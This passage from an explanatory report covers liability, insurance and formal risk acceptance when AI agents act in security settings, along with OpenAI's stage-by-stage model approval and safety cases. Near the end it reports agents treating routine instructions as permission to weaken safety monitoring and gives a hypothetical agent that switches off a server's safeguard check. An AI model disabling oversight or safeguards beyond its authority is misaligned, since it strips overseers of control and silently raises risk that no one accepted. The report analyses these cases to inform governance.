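OpenAI has published reasoning in which one AI agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized". The law can treat a company as knowing some of what its employees know, but an AI agent is not an employee, and it is far from clear that a court would attribute the agent's reasoning to OpenAI. Evidence of what OpenAI's staff knew in May and June would be a stronger basis for showing what the company knew.

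The nonprofit also relies on California's ban on blaming an AI's autonomy. According to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill, the ban covers operators, suppliers and developers but does not divide the loss among them. A supplier sued over an agent could still argue that the developer's model was at fault.

Product liability claims have made progress in cases about chatbots. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had used the company's chatbot. George Mason University (2026) presents the line between a product and a service as an important question in the case. A federal judge in Florida let product liability claims go ahead, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 without a trial. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes a court's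 decision to manage twelve cases about psychological harm together. The decision was procedural and did not address liability.

These cases would do little to help a company like Hugging Face, because product liability rarely covers a business's financial losses. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. But it compensates only individuals, mainly for injury, damaged property and lost personal files.

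The closest precedent for a mistake by a defensive tool is CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024, which did not involve an AI agent. The update to the company's EDR software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines cancelled some 7,000 flights and sued CrowdStrike for losses that it put at more than $500 million. CrowdStrike argued that their contract limited what Delta could claim. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia allowed Delta to pursue claims including gross negligence and computer trespass. The ruling did not decide whether CrowdStrike was liable, but it shows that a contractual cap may not protect a supplier from a claim of gross negligence.

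### A supplier's AI isolates a hospital server

Suppose an English hospital pays a supplier to watch its network. The supplier's AI agent, built on another company's model, is allowed to isolate office computers without asking. At 3.10 one morning it mistakes a new backup job for ransomware and isolates the server that sends blood test results to the wards. Laboratory staff phone urgent results through but miss one that shows a dangerously high potassium level. At 4.40 the patient's heart stops. She survives with lasting injuries. An engineer reconnects the server at 5.10.

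The hospital is the first to answer to the patient, because it owes her a duty of care that it cannot escape by hiring a supplier. Her lawyers have to show that the hospital failed to take reasonable care, perhaps by leaving too few people to make the calls, and that she would probably have avoided the injury if the result had arrived on time. They don't have to prove that the AI was badly designed. If the hospital had a sound backup procedure and enough staff to follow it, she might not win on the mistaken isolation alone. The duty of candour also requires the hospital to tell her what happened and apologise.

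She could sue the supplier too. Anyone who cuts off a hospital server can foresee that a patient might be hurt, but she has no contract with the supplier and would have to persuade a court that it owed her a duty of care.

The ICO might treat the loss of access to test results as a personal data breach and examine whether the safeguards were appropriate. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects English hospitals, would ask whether patients were safe while the server was down. The hospital would have to explain to both regulators why it let an agent act on its network and how it had prepared for a mistake. Forwarding the supplier's explanation of the false positive would not be enough.

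The contract claim depends on why the agent was able to isolate that server. If the contract limited the agent to office computers and the supplier configured it wrongly, the supplier broke the contract. If the hospital was supposed to list its clinical servers and forgot this one, much of the fault is its own. If the hospital had agreed that the agent could isolate any server, it would have to show that the supplier failed to use reasonable care and skill. One mistake would be weak evidence of such a failure, since even a tool that is right 99% of the time will sometimes isolate a healthy machine.

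Suppose the patient's claim is worth £400,000, the outage cost the hospital £180,000, and the contract caps the supplier's liability at £150,000. The cap does not bind the patient. If the hospital pays her in full, it can ask a court to make the supplier contribute. If the court puts 60% of the blame on the supplier, the supplier would owe £240,000 towards her claim and the capped £150,000 towards the hospital's own costs. The hospital would bear the remaining £190,000. But if the contract clearly applies the cap to such contributions as well, the hospital would recover only £150,000 in total and bear £430,000, more than twice as much.

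The supplier might try to recover its loss from the model's developer. It would have to show that the model failed to do what the developer had promised, and that the supplier's own instructions and settings were not the cause. Developers often promise little in their standard terms and cap what they will pay.

| Who asks | Who answers | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| The patient | The hospital, and perhaps the supplier | The time of the test result, the telephone log, the staff rota, the backup procedure and her medical notes |
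| The regulators | The hospital, and the supplier for its own data protection duties | The policy that let the AI act, the results of tests and exercises, and the reasons for reporting the incident or not |
| The hospital, under the contract | The supplier | The contract, the agent's permissions that night, the list of protected servers with its history of changes, and the agent's log |
| The supplier, under its own contract | The model's developer | The model version, the instructions it received, its outputs and the actions it took |

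Most of the technical records would be on the supplier's computers. In England an injured patient usually has three years to start a claim, and a party to a contract has six. If the supplier deletes its agent's logs after 90 days, the hospital may later be unable to show who was at fault. The contract should require the supplier to keep the logs for six years and hand them over on request.

### Whether insurance pays

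The supplier's insurance matters to the hospital, because a small supplier without cover may be unable to pay. Insurers have started to exclude some losses caused by AI. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced three optional exclusions for general liability policies:

- Form CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation.
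- Form CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury.
- Form CG 35 08 applies to separate policies that cover products and completed work.

All three concern generative AI, which they define as a machine-learning system that can create content or responses, such as text, images or code. An agent built on a large language model would probably meet this definition, but a fixed rule would not. If the hospital's supplier had a policy with form CG 40 47, its cover for the patient's injury could therefore depend on whether an agent or a fixed rule isolated the server. The form excludes harm "arising out of" generative AI, a phrase American courts often interpret broadly, so the exclusion might apply even if the supplier argued that the injury came from a lost connection rather than from anything the AI wrote.

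The American insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a wider exclusion for policies that cover directors, managers of benefit plans and professional errors. It applies to claims arising from almost any use, deployment or development of AI. This could be a bigger problem for the hospital, because a security supplier would normally use its professional errors policy to pay a customer's claim.

Neither company's exclusion automatically changes a separate cyber policy, the kind most organisations buy to cover breaches, but a cyber insurer can still write its own exclusion. Technology companies often buy cyber and professional errors cover in one policy, so they need to check which parts an AI exclusion affects. Some insurers have instead made their cover for AI explicit. In 2024 Coalition, a specialist cyber insurer, added wording to confirm that its policies cover security failures caused by AI.

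Even a cyber policy that doesn't mention AI might pay nothing for the hospital's outage. Many policies cover lost income after an attack, but there was no attack. The hospital would need cover for "system failure", meaning an unplanned outage that no intruder caused. Such cover often starts only after a waiting period of eight hours or more, and the server was down for two. The patient's claim would go to the state-run scheme that covers most negligence claims against National Health Service hospitals.

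The attacker's identity can matter more to an insurer than the use of AI. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, has required standalone cyber policies to exclude some attacks backed by governments. The insurer of a company in Binance's position might therefore focus more on the FBI's statement about North Korea than on the hijacked tool.

An operator whose agents attack somebody else faces a different dispute with its insurer, because liability policies commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing by the policyholder. The insurer might argue that an agent's break-in was deliberate, and the operator would reply that nobody at the company ordered it. That reply is easier to make about the Medicare portal, where the task was health research, than about a test in which the operator had told its agents to hack.

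## Accepting remaining risk for the organisation

Insurance may repay part of a loss, but an organisation first has to decide which risks to accept. The dental distributor's chief executive has to decide whether to accept the risk from the outdated delivery software. An AI tool has proposed leaving the software unfixed, and a replacement is eight months away.

### A worked example

Accepting a risk properly takes seven steps. The table uses invented figures to show the record the distributor might keep. The record covers a full year because software projects often run late.

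| Step | The distributor's entry |
|---|---|
| Describe the weakness | The delivery server no longer gets security updates. An intruder who reaches it could stop deliveries for a week. |
| Estimate likelihood and loss | A 5% chance over the year of losing £2 million, or £100,000 on average |
| Compare the fix | £250,000 for contractors to finish the replacement within weeks |
| Add safeguards | £20,000 to let only four machines connect to the server and to check this daily. The chance falls to about 2% and the average loss to £40,000. |
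| Find who has authority | Company rules reserve any risk that could cost more than £1 million for the chief executive |
| Sign | The chief executive, on the CISO's advice and after hearing from the operations director |
| Set an expiry | One year, or sooner if a daily check fails, an intruder reaches the server or the replacement slips again |

AI can do much of the work in the first four steps. It can match the server's software against lists of known flaws, look up how often attackers exploit them and draft the cost comparison. But its proposal to leave the weakness unfixed is only a recommendation until the chief executive signs.

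The company adds safeguards before anyone signs, so the chief executive accepts only the risk that remains. The safeguards cost £20,000 and reduce the average loss by £60,000. With them in place, the £250,000 fix would save at most another £40,000 over the year.

The rule on authority uses the possible loss of £2 million, not the average loss of £100,000. If it used the average, a manager allowed to accept risks of up to £150,000 could accept this one, and could bring almost any risk within the limit by estimating a lower probability.

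### Why the average loss does not settle it

On average, accepting the risk looks worthwhile even without the safeguards, because £100,000 is less than £250,000. But as with containment, the average doesn't show whether the company could survive the full £2 million loss.

The 5% is also little better than a guess. The fix would cost less than the average loss if the true figure were above 12.5%, and the distributor has had too few incidents to tell 5% from 12.5%. Even twenty years without a serious attack on the server would be consistent with a yearly chance of up to 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. An intruder has just logged in to this server with a stolen password, so its quieter years may be a poor guide to the current risk.

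Accepting a risk one year at a time can make a bad decision look good at every renewal. Suppose the replacement is repeatedly delayed and the company adds no safeguards. Each year the chief executive compares an average loss of £100,000 with a £250,000 fix and decides to wait. After three years the average losses total £300,000, more than the fix would have cost. The chance of at least one successful attack in five years is about 23%. Anyone renewing an acceptance should therefore compare the cost of the fix with the total losses it would prevent over the years.

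Harm to outsiders can also change this decision. If a week without deliveries cost each of the 2,000 dental practices £1,500, their £3 million in losses would bring the total to £5 million, and the average loss would equal the cost of the fix. The practices have not agreed to bear this risk, and the chief executive cannot accept it on their behalf or waive a legal duty by signing. The UK GDPR lets a company consider cost when choosing security measures, but the measures must still be appropriate.

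Finally, a risk that seems small by itself may be one of many. If the distributor has accepted 40 unrelated risks, each with a 5% chance of occurring in a given year, the chance that at least one occurs that year is 87%. Somebody needs to review the whole list before the distributor accepts another risk.

### The authorising official

US federal agencies follow a stricter procedure. NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-37 revision 2, 2018) requires the authorising official to accept a system's risk before the system starts operating.

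The official bases the decision on an authorisation package. It contains the system's security and privacy plans, reports on how well its safeguards work, and a plan of action and milestones, which lists the defects the agency intends to fix and by when. Other people can do most of the work.

| Task | Who may do it |
|---|---|
| Test the safeguards | Assessors, including outside contractors |
| Assemble the package | The system's owner, with help from automated tools |
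| Analyse the risk and choose a response | The authorising official or a designated representative |
| Accept the risk and authorise the system | The authorising official only |

NIST (2021) confirms that the authorising official's representative can take on every duty except approving the package and accepting the risk. The system's owner cannot be the authorising official, because they would be judging a system they are responsible for delivering. However, the 2018 guidance allows a mission or business owner to serve as the authorising official, and that person may also want the system running soon.

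An agency can appoint many authorising officials, but none of them can delegate the acceptance of risk to a deputy. The US Air Force has had more than two dozen such officials, according to *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a study of the authorisation process for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Carroll also notes that contractors cannot accept risk for the government. An AI system cannot accept it either, because it is not an official.

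NIST's stated purpose is accountability, and the ban serves it. If officials could delegate risk acceptance to their deputies, each could later claim that the other had made the decision. The person who signs also needs to be senior enough to refuse, which may mean telling a general or an agency head that a system has to wait. Because only a few people can sign, systems have to queue for approval.

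The official also has to consider risks beyond the one system. NIST warns that authorising officials may have a narrow view and accept risks to the whole organisation without realising it. The federal process therefore addresses the problem of the 40 small risks by requiring them to consult the agency's senior official for risk management before making a final decision.

When the official accepts a defect, the agency does not have to list it in the plan of action, which sets out the defects to be fixed. This could encourage people to forget accepted risks, although the defect stays in the assessment reports and staff should watch for changes that make it more dangerous.

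An authorisation normally has an end date. An agency with good continuous monitoring can replace the date with regular reviews, an arrangement NIST calls ongoing authorisation. Automated reports then supply the evidence, but the official remains "responsible and accountable for explicitly understanding and accepting the risk". NIST refers to an "automated authorization decision" in a passage about how software can deliver the official's conditions to the system's owner. In the context of the rest of the guidance, the phrase does not mean that software can accept a risk.

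### Risk owners in companies

Private companies have more freedom. ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security, requires an organisation to identify an owner for each risk, who approves the plan for dealing with it and accepts whatever risk remains. Under the standard, the owner can hold any rank and can also manage the system that carries the risk. The operations director could therefore accept the risk of the old delivery software, even though a delay would save money in the operations budget.

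GitLab, a software company that publishes many of its internal rules, adds further checks in its *Security and Technology Operational Risk Management (STORM) Program & Procedures*. It scores each risk by multiplying its likelihood (1 to 6) by its impact (1 to 5), and senior leaders decide each year how high a score the company can tolerate. A risk owner, usually a senior manager or director, may propose accepting a risk above that level if fixing it would cost more than it is worth. A vice-president must also approve, and so must a member of the executive group if the risk is critical, meaning it scores 26 or more. All of them must reassess the risk and renew their approval every year.

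| | US federal agency | ISO/IEC 27001 | GitLab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who accepts | The authorising official | The risk owner | The risk owner and a vice-president, plus a top executive for critical risks |
| Can the person running the system accept alone? | No | Yes, unless the organisation forbids it | Only a vice-president can, and not for critical risks |
| When the decision comes up again | On a set date, or at regular reviews | When the organisation chooses | Every year |

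GitLab waives the second approval for a high risk when the risk owner is a vice-president, so the person who would have to pay for the fix can decide alone not to make it.

A scoring system can also hide a large loss. GitLab averages the impact over six categories, including money, reputation and legal consequences. Suppose a fraud would cost more than $1 million, which gets the top financial score of 5, but would score only 2 in each of the other categories. The average is 2.5. Multiplying that by a likelihood of 4 gives a score of 10, which GitLab labels low. If its leaders had chosen a neutral attitude to risk that year, the score would fall within tolerance and nobody would need to sign an acceptance.

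GitLab's likelihood score depends on how much expertise an attacker needs, so it cannot be converted into a yearly probability such as the distributor's 5%. GitLab acknowledges that its scores are subjective and asks managers to check them. For large losses, a simple rule based on the worst plausible cost, like the distributor's £1 million limit, would be harder to get round.

### Accepting a risk by neglect

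A company can also run a risk for years without anyone signing to accept it. Capita's tests had found weak controls before the 2023 attack. In its penalty notice, the ICO wrote that the company had either failed to address a known weakness or "assumed the risk for it", and neither explanation helped Capita. A signed acceptance might not have prevented the fine, but someone would have had to write down why the company was leaving the weakness in place, and the reasons might have looked poor enough to change the decision.

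AI tools that rank weaknesses can make neglect harder to notice. Suppose the distributor has 3,000 known weaknesses, and each month its staff fix the 200 that the tool ranks highest. The tool has no authority to accept the risk from the other 2,800, and no manager has looked at them. The company is still exposed to that risk, but the ranking makes it look as if someone decided to accept it.

The CISO could accept many of the 2,800 weaknesses as a class, since nobody could write a separate acceptance for each. She might sign a rule that lets low-scoring weaknesses go unfixed for 90 days if they affect only office computers. The tool would apply her decision, and she would answer for it. A weakness outside the rule, such as the one on the delivery server, would still need its own record.

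An expired acceptance leads to the same kind of neglect. When a grant of autonomy expires, AI can go back to asking for approval, but an old server is just as vulnerable after its acceptance expires. A US agency is not supposed to run a system without an authorisation, but the distributor will not stop deliveries because of a missed date, so it needs another default. It could require the CISO to report any lapsed acceptance to the board within a week.

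### The case for automating the evidence

Approving a system means little if the person signing does not understand the risk. Carroll, a major in the US Space Force, argues that officials in the US military's approval process often sign without that understanding. An authorising official may be responsible for hundreds of systems with only a handful of staff. Few officials know all those systems well, so they treat complete and familiar paperwork as a sign that a project is sound, and a package that "looks right" is approved more easily regardless of how secure the system is.

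The people who check the paperwork also have difficulties, because a proper assessment requires knowledge of the software, the likely attackers and the military mission, and few people have all three. Carroll describes assessors who demand documents about physical hardware for systems that run in the cloud. She calls the result "compliance theater", in which staff complete checklists without finding the real risks. The documents also go out of date while they wait in the queue.

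Officials have little reason to hurry because they answer for breaches but have rarely answered for delay, although Congress now requires the military to set time limits and justify delays in writing. Delay can be dangerous. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that civilians had died because fixes to military software were waiting for approval. This is one person's belief, and Carroll does not describe the event, but a security patch awaiting approval clearly leaves a system exposed.

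She proposes several changes that use AI:

- **Machine-readable evidence:** projects would submit security records in a standard format that software can check and update, in place of documents and PDFs.
- **Continuous testing:** once a system has the most important safeguards, AI agents would repeatedly attack it, without warning, to find weaknesses that matter to its mission.
- **Reuse of approvals:** a system approved by one military official could be used throughout the armed forces. AI agents would pass new information about its weaknesses to every unit that runs it.

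Automatic reuse would not cover some systems, including those for nuclear command, nuclear submarines and piloted next-generation fighter aircraft. Carroll also rejects a bolder proposal from the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the US military, to skip security checks before a system enters use and make suppliers pay if something goes wrong. She argues that a payment cannot undo the loss of secret data or a failed mission.

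The proposals would suit the distributor's record well. It accepts the risk on the assumption that only four machines can connect to the delivery server. Software can check that every day, and an AI agent can try to get in from a fifth machine. If the agent succeeds, the company learns within a day that the 2% estimate is wrong, rather than at the yearly review.

But AI testing would not remove the longest delays that Carroll identifies. She concludes that new suppliers lose the most time in the first half of the process, when they search for an official with the right authority and try to find out what that official requires. Publishing who has the authority and what they require would help more, and would not need AI. The size of any time saving from AI testing is also unknown. Carroll found no consistent government figures on how long approvals take and relied on practitioners' accounts.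 One security firm's survey of 20 projects found that some took as long as 36 months.

### Her warnings about AI

Carroll warns of automation bias, inaccurate results and "cognitive off-loading", in which people stop thinking about a problem because a machine is handling it. An agent that collects information about weaknesses from across the government would also be a valuable target for attackers. She wants to test such an agent on unclassified systems where a breach would do little harm before connecting it more widely, and she would permanently exclude nuclear command systems.

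She defends the proposals by arguing that assessors already rely on checklists they do not fully understand, so over-reliance is not a new danger. This is a fair point, but human assessors make different mistakes from one another, while one AI tool used by every agency could miss the same flaw everywhere. Ten thousand failed attacks by the same model are also much weaker evidence of security than they seem, because none of them will test a method the model never generates.

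Carroll would retrain the existing compliance staff to supervise the AI testers. But if those staff cannot judge a modern software system, it is unclear why they could judge an AI's assessment of one. She accepts that some people will still need deep technical knowledge to check the results, so her plan reduces the need for scarce experts but does not remove it.

### Whether the official still decides

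An official who relies on AI evidence can still make the decision, just as authorising officials have always relied on other people's tests. Whether they do depends on which part of the judgement the AI has taken over. A tool that reports 400 failed attempts to reach the payroll records has supplied evidence for the official to weigh, but one that reports "residual risk: acceptable" has made the judgement that NIST reserves for the official, who may then only sign it.

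AI could give officials more time to think. An official responsible for 300 systems who works 1,600 hours a year has little more than five hours for each, even with no other duties. If AI could reliably show that 270 systems had not changed in any way that mattered, the official could spend about 53 hours on each of the other 30. *Stewards of Mission Risk* (Stempfley, Letteer and Sienkiewicz, 2026), written by former US defence officials, describes the authorising official as a "mission-risk executive" and rejects the image of the role as a bureaucratic signature. Good use of AI could bring the job closer to that description. But the gain disappears if the tool is wrong about the 270, because nobody will be checking them.

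Reusing approvals is a harder question because federal rules treat a system's risk as a product of its technology, users and mission. Carroll accepts this and notes that software may be safe enough in one setting but not in another. Yet her proposal would let the Army use a system as soon as an Air Force official approved it. That official would not have considered the Army's mission, and no Army official would have accepted the risk beforehand.

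Whoever writes the rule on reuse is probably best treated as accepting the risk for the whole class of systems it covers. In Carroll's plan that would be the chief information officers of the military and the intelligence agencies. They would then need to define the class narrowly enough to know what risk they were accepting. Army officials could still withdraw a system later if tests showed a higher risk, but having that power would not mean they had accepted the system's risk.

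An agency could test whether its officials still make the decisions themselves by planting errors, as a SOC can with approval requests. It might give an official the evidence for a fictitious system, with a serious flaw hidden in it and a reassuring AI summary attached. It could also ask an official to explain, without the tool's help, who would suffer if an approved system failed and what would make the official withdraw the approval. An official who cannot answer has accepted the risk without understanding it, and would have done the same without AI.

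### How an AI laboratory approves its models

AI laboratories have to accept risks from systems they are still learning to control. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release. A Japanese news article about the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), reports that a model must pass a safety review, covering both the model and its safeguards, before moving to the next stage.

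| Stage | Where the model works | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment | Isolation and monitoring |
| Use by staff | OpenAI's ordinary systems, with access to the internet, internal messages and source code | Training the model to behave as intended, filters and monitoring |
| Public release | Customers' tasks and systems | The model's training, filters and later investigation of misuse |

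OpenAI describes letting its staff use a model as a major change in risk. Even before public release, the model's mistakes can damage the systems that OpenAI uses to build and run its products. Waiting until the public release to do the most careful review would therefore be too late.

Under *Managing frontier AI risk*, an internal Safety Advisory Group can check decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders approve or reject its recommendations. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group also assesses residual risk and advises the leaders on whether a model is safe enough to release. These arrangements may change, as OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its safety rules (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety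 Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, 2026).

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, includes something similar to the distributor's expiry conditions. When OpenAI accepts a model's remaining risk, it records why the risk is acceptable and which foreseeable changes could invalidate that reasoning. If OpenAI cannot rule out that a model has reached a dangerous level of ability, it may treat the model as though it has.

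The potential harm is far greater than the distributor's £2 million. The governance framework covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. The *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Most of the people who might suffer have no say in the decision, and the leaders who approve a release also run the business that profits from it. NIST's rule against owners authorising their own systems was meant to prevent a similar conflict of interest.

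Outside assessors can reduce this conflict but not remove it. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangement includes rules on conflicts of interest and publication. Public findings would make it harder for OpenAI's leaders to accept a risk quietly, but they would still decide whether to accept it.

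### What a safety case adds

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing the most advanced training runs. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments about a system's risk. Other dangerous industries already use them. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft or nuclear power.

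A safety case is an argument for why the safeguards are enough, whereas a checklist only records which ones exist. For the distributor, the main claim might be that an intruder with a clerk's password cannot reach the delivery server. This depends on only four machines being able to connect to the server, the clerk having no access to any of them, and the daily check working. A reviewer can challenge each point separately. If the night contractor's remote access tool can also connect, the argument fails, even though every safeguard on the checklist is in place.

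A safety case might have helped OpenAI's on-call staff in June 2026, when they advised against stopping a hacking test even though they knew agents were exchanging messages. If the case had depended on the agents being isolated from one another, their messages would have invalidated it. The staff would have had a clear reason to stop the test or to ask someone with authority to accept the new risk.

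A safety case can still look right while leaving out the most important objection, because the people who write it usually want the project to continue. It also cannot settle how much risk is acceptable. Two people could agree that a training run has a 1% chance of a serious breakout but disagree about whether to start it, so somebody still has to decide and answer for the decision.

### When an agent weakens a safeguard

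In October 2026 OpenAI reported cases in which its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. Each change increased OpenAI's risk, and no authorised person had accepted the increase. The agents had the technical access to make the changes, but access to a control does not include the authority to accept the risk of turning it off.

The same thing could happen at the distributor. Suppose someone makes an ordinary request for an AI agent to speed up the delivery server before the Monday rush. The agent finds that the daily connection check slows the server, so it switches the check off, and deliveries run faster. But the chief executive accepted a 2% chance of a £2 million loss because that check was in place. If the chance is now back to 5%, the average loss has risen by £60,000 a year, and the signed record no longer describes the company's actual risk.

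The distributor should list the safeguards each acceptance depends on and deny its agents permission to change them. Telling the agent to be careful is a weak remedy, because it may not recognise the check as a safeguard. A request to switch off a safeguard should go to the person who signed the acceptance, even if it comes from a manager and concerns only the server's speed. A separate system should confirm that the daily check is still running, since an agent that can turn off the check may be able to turn off the check's alarm too.
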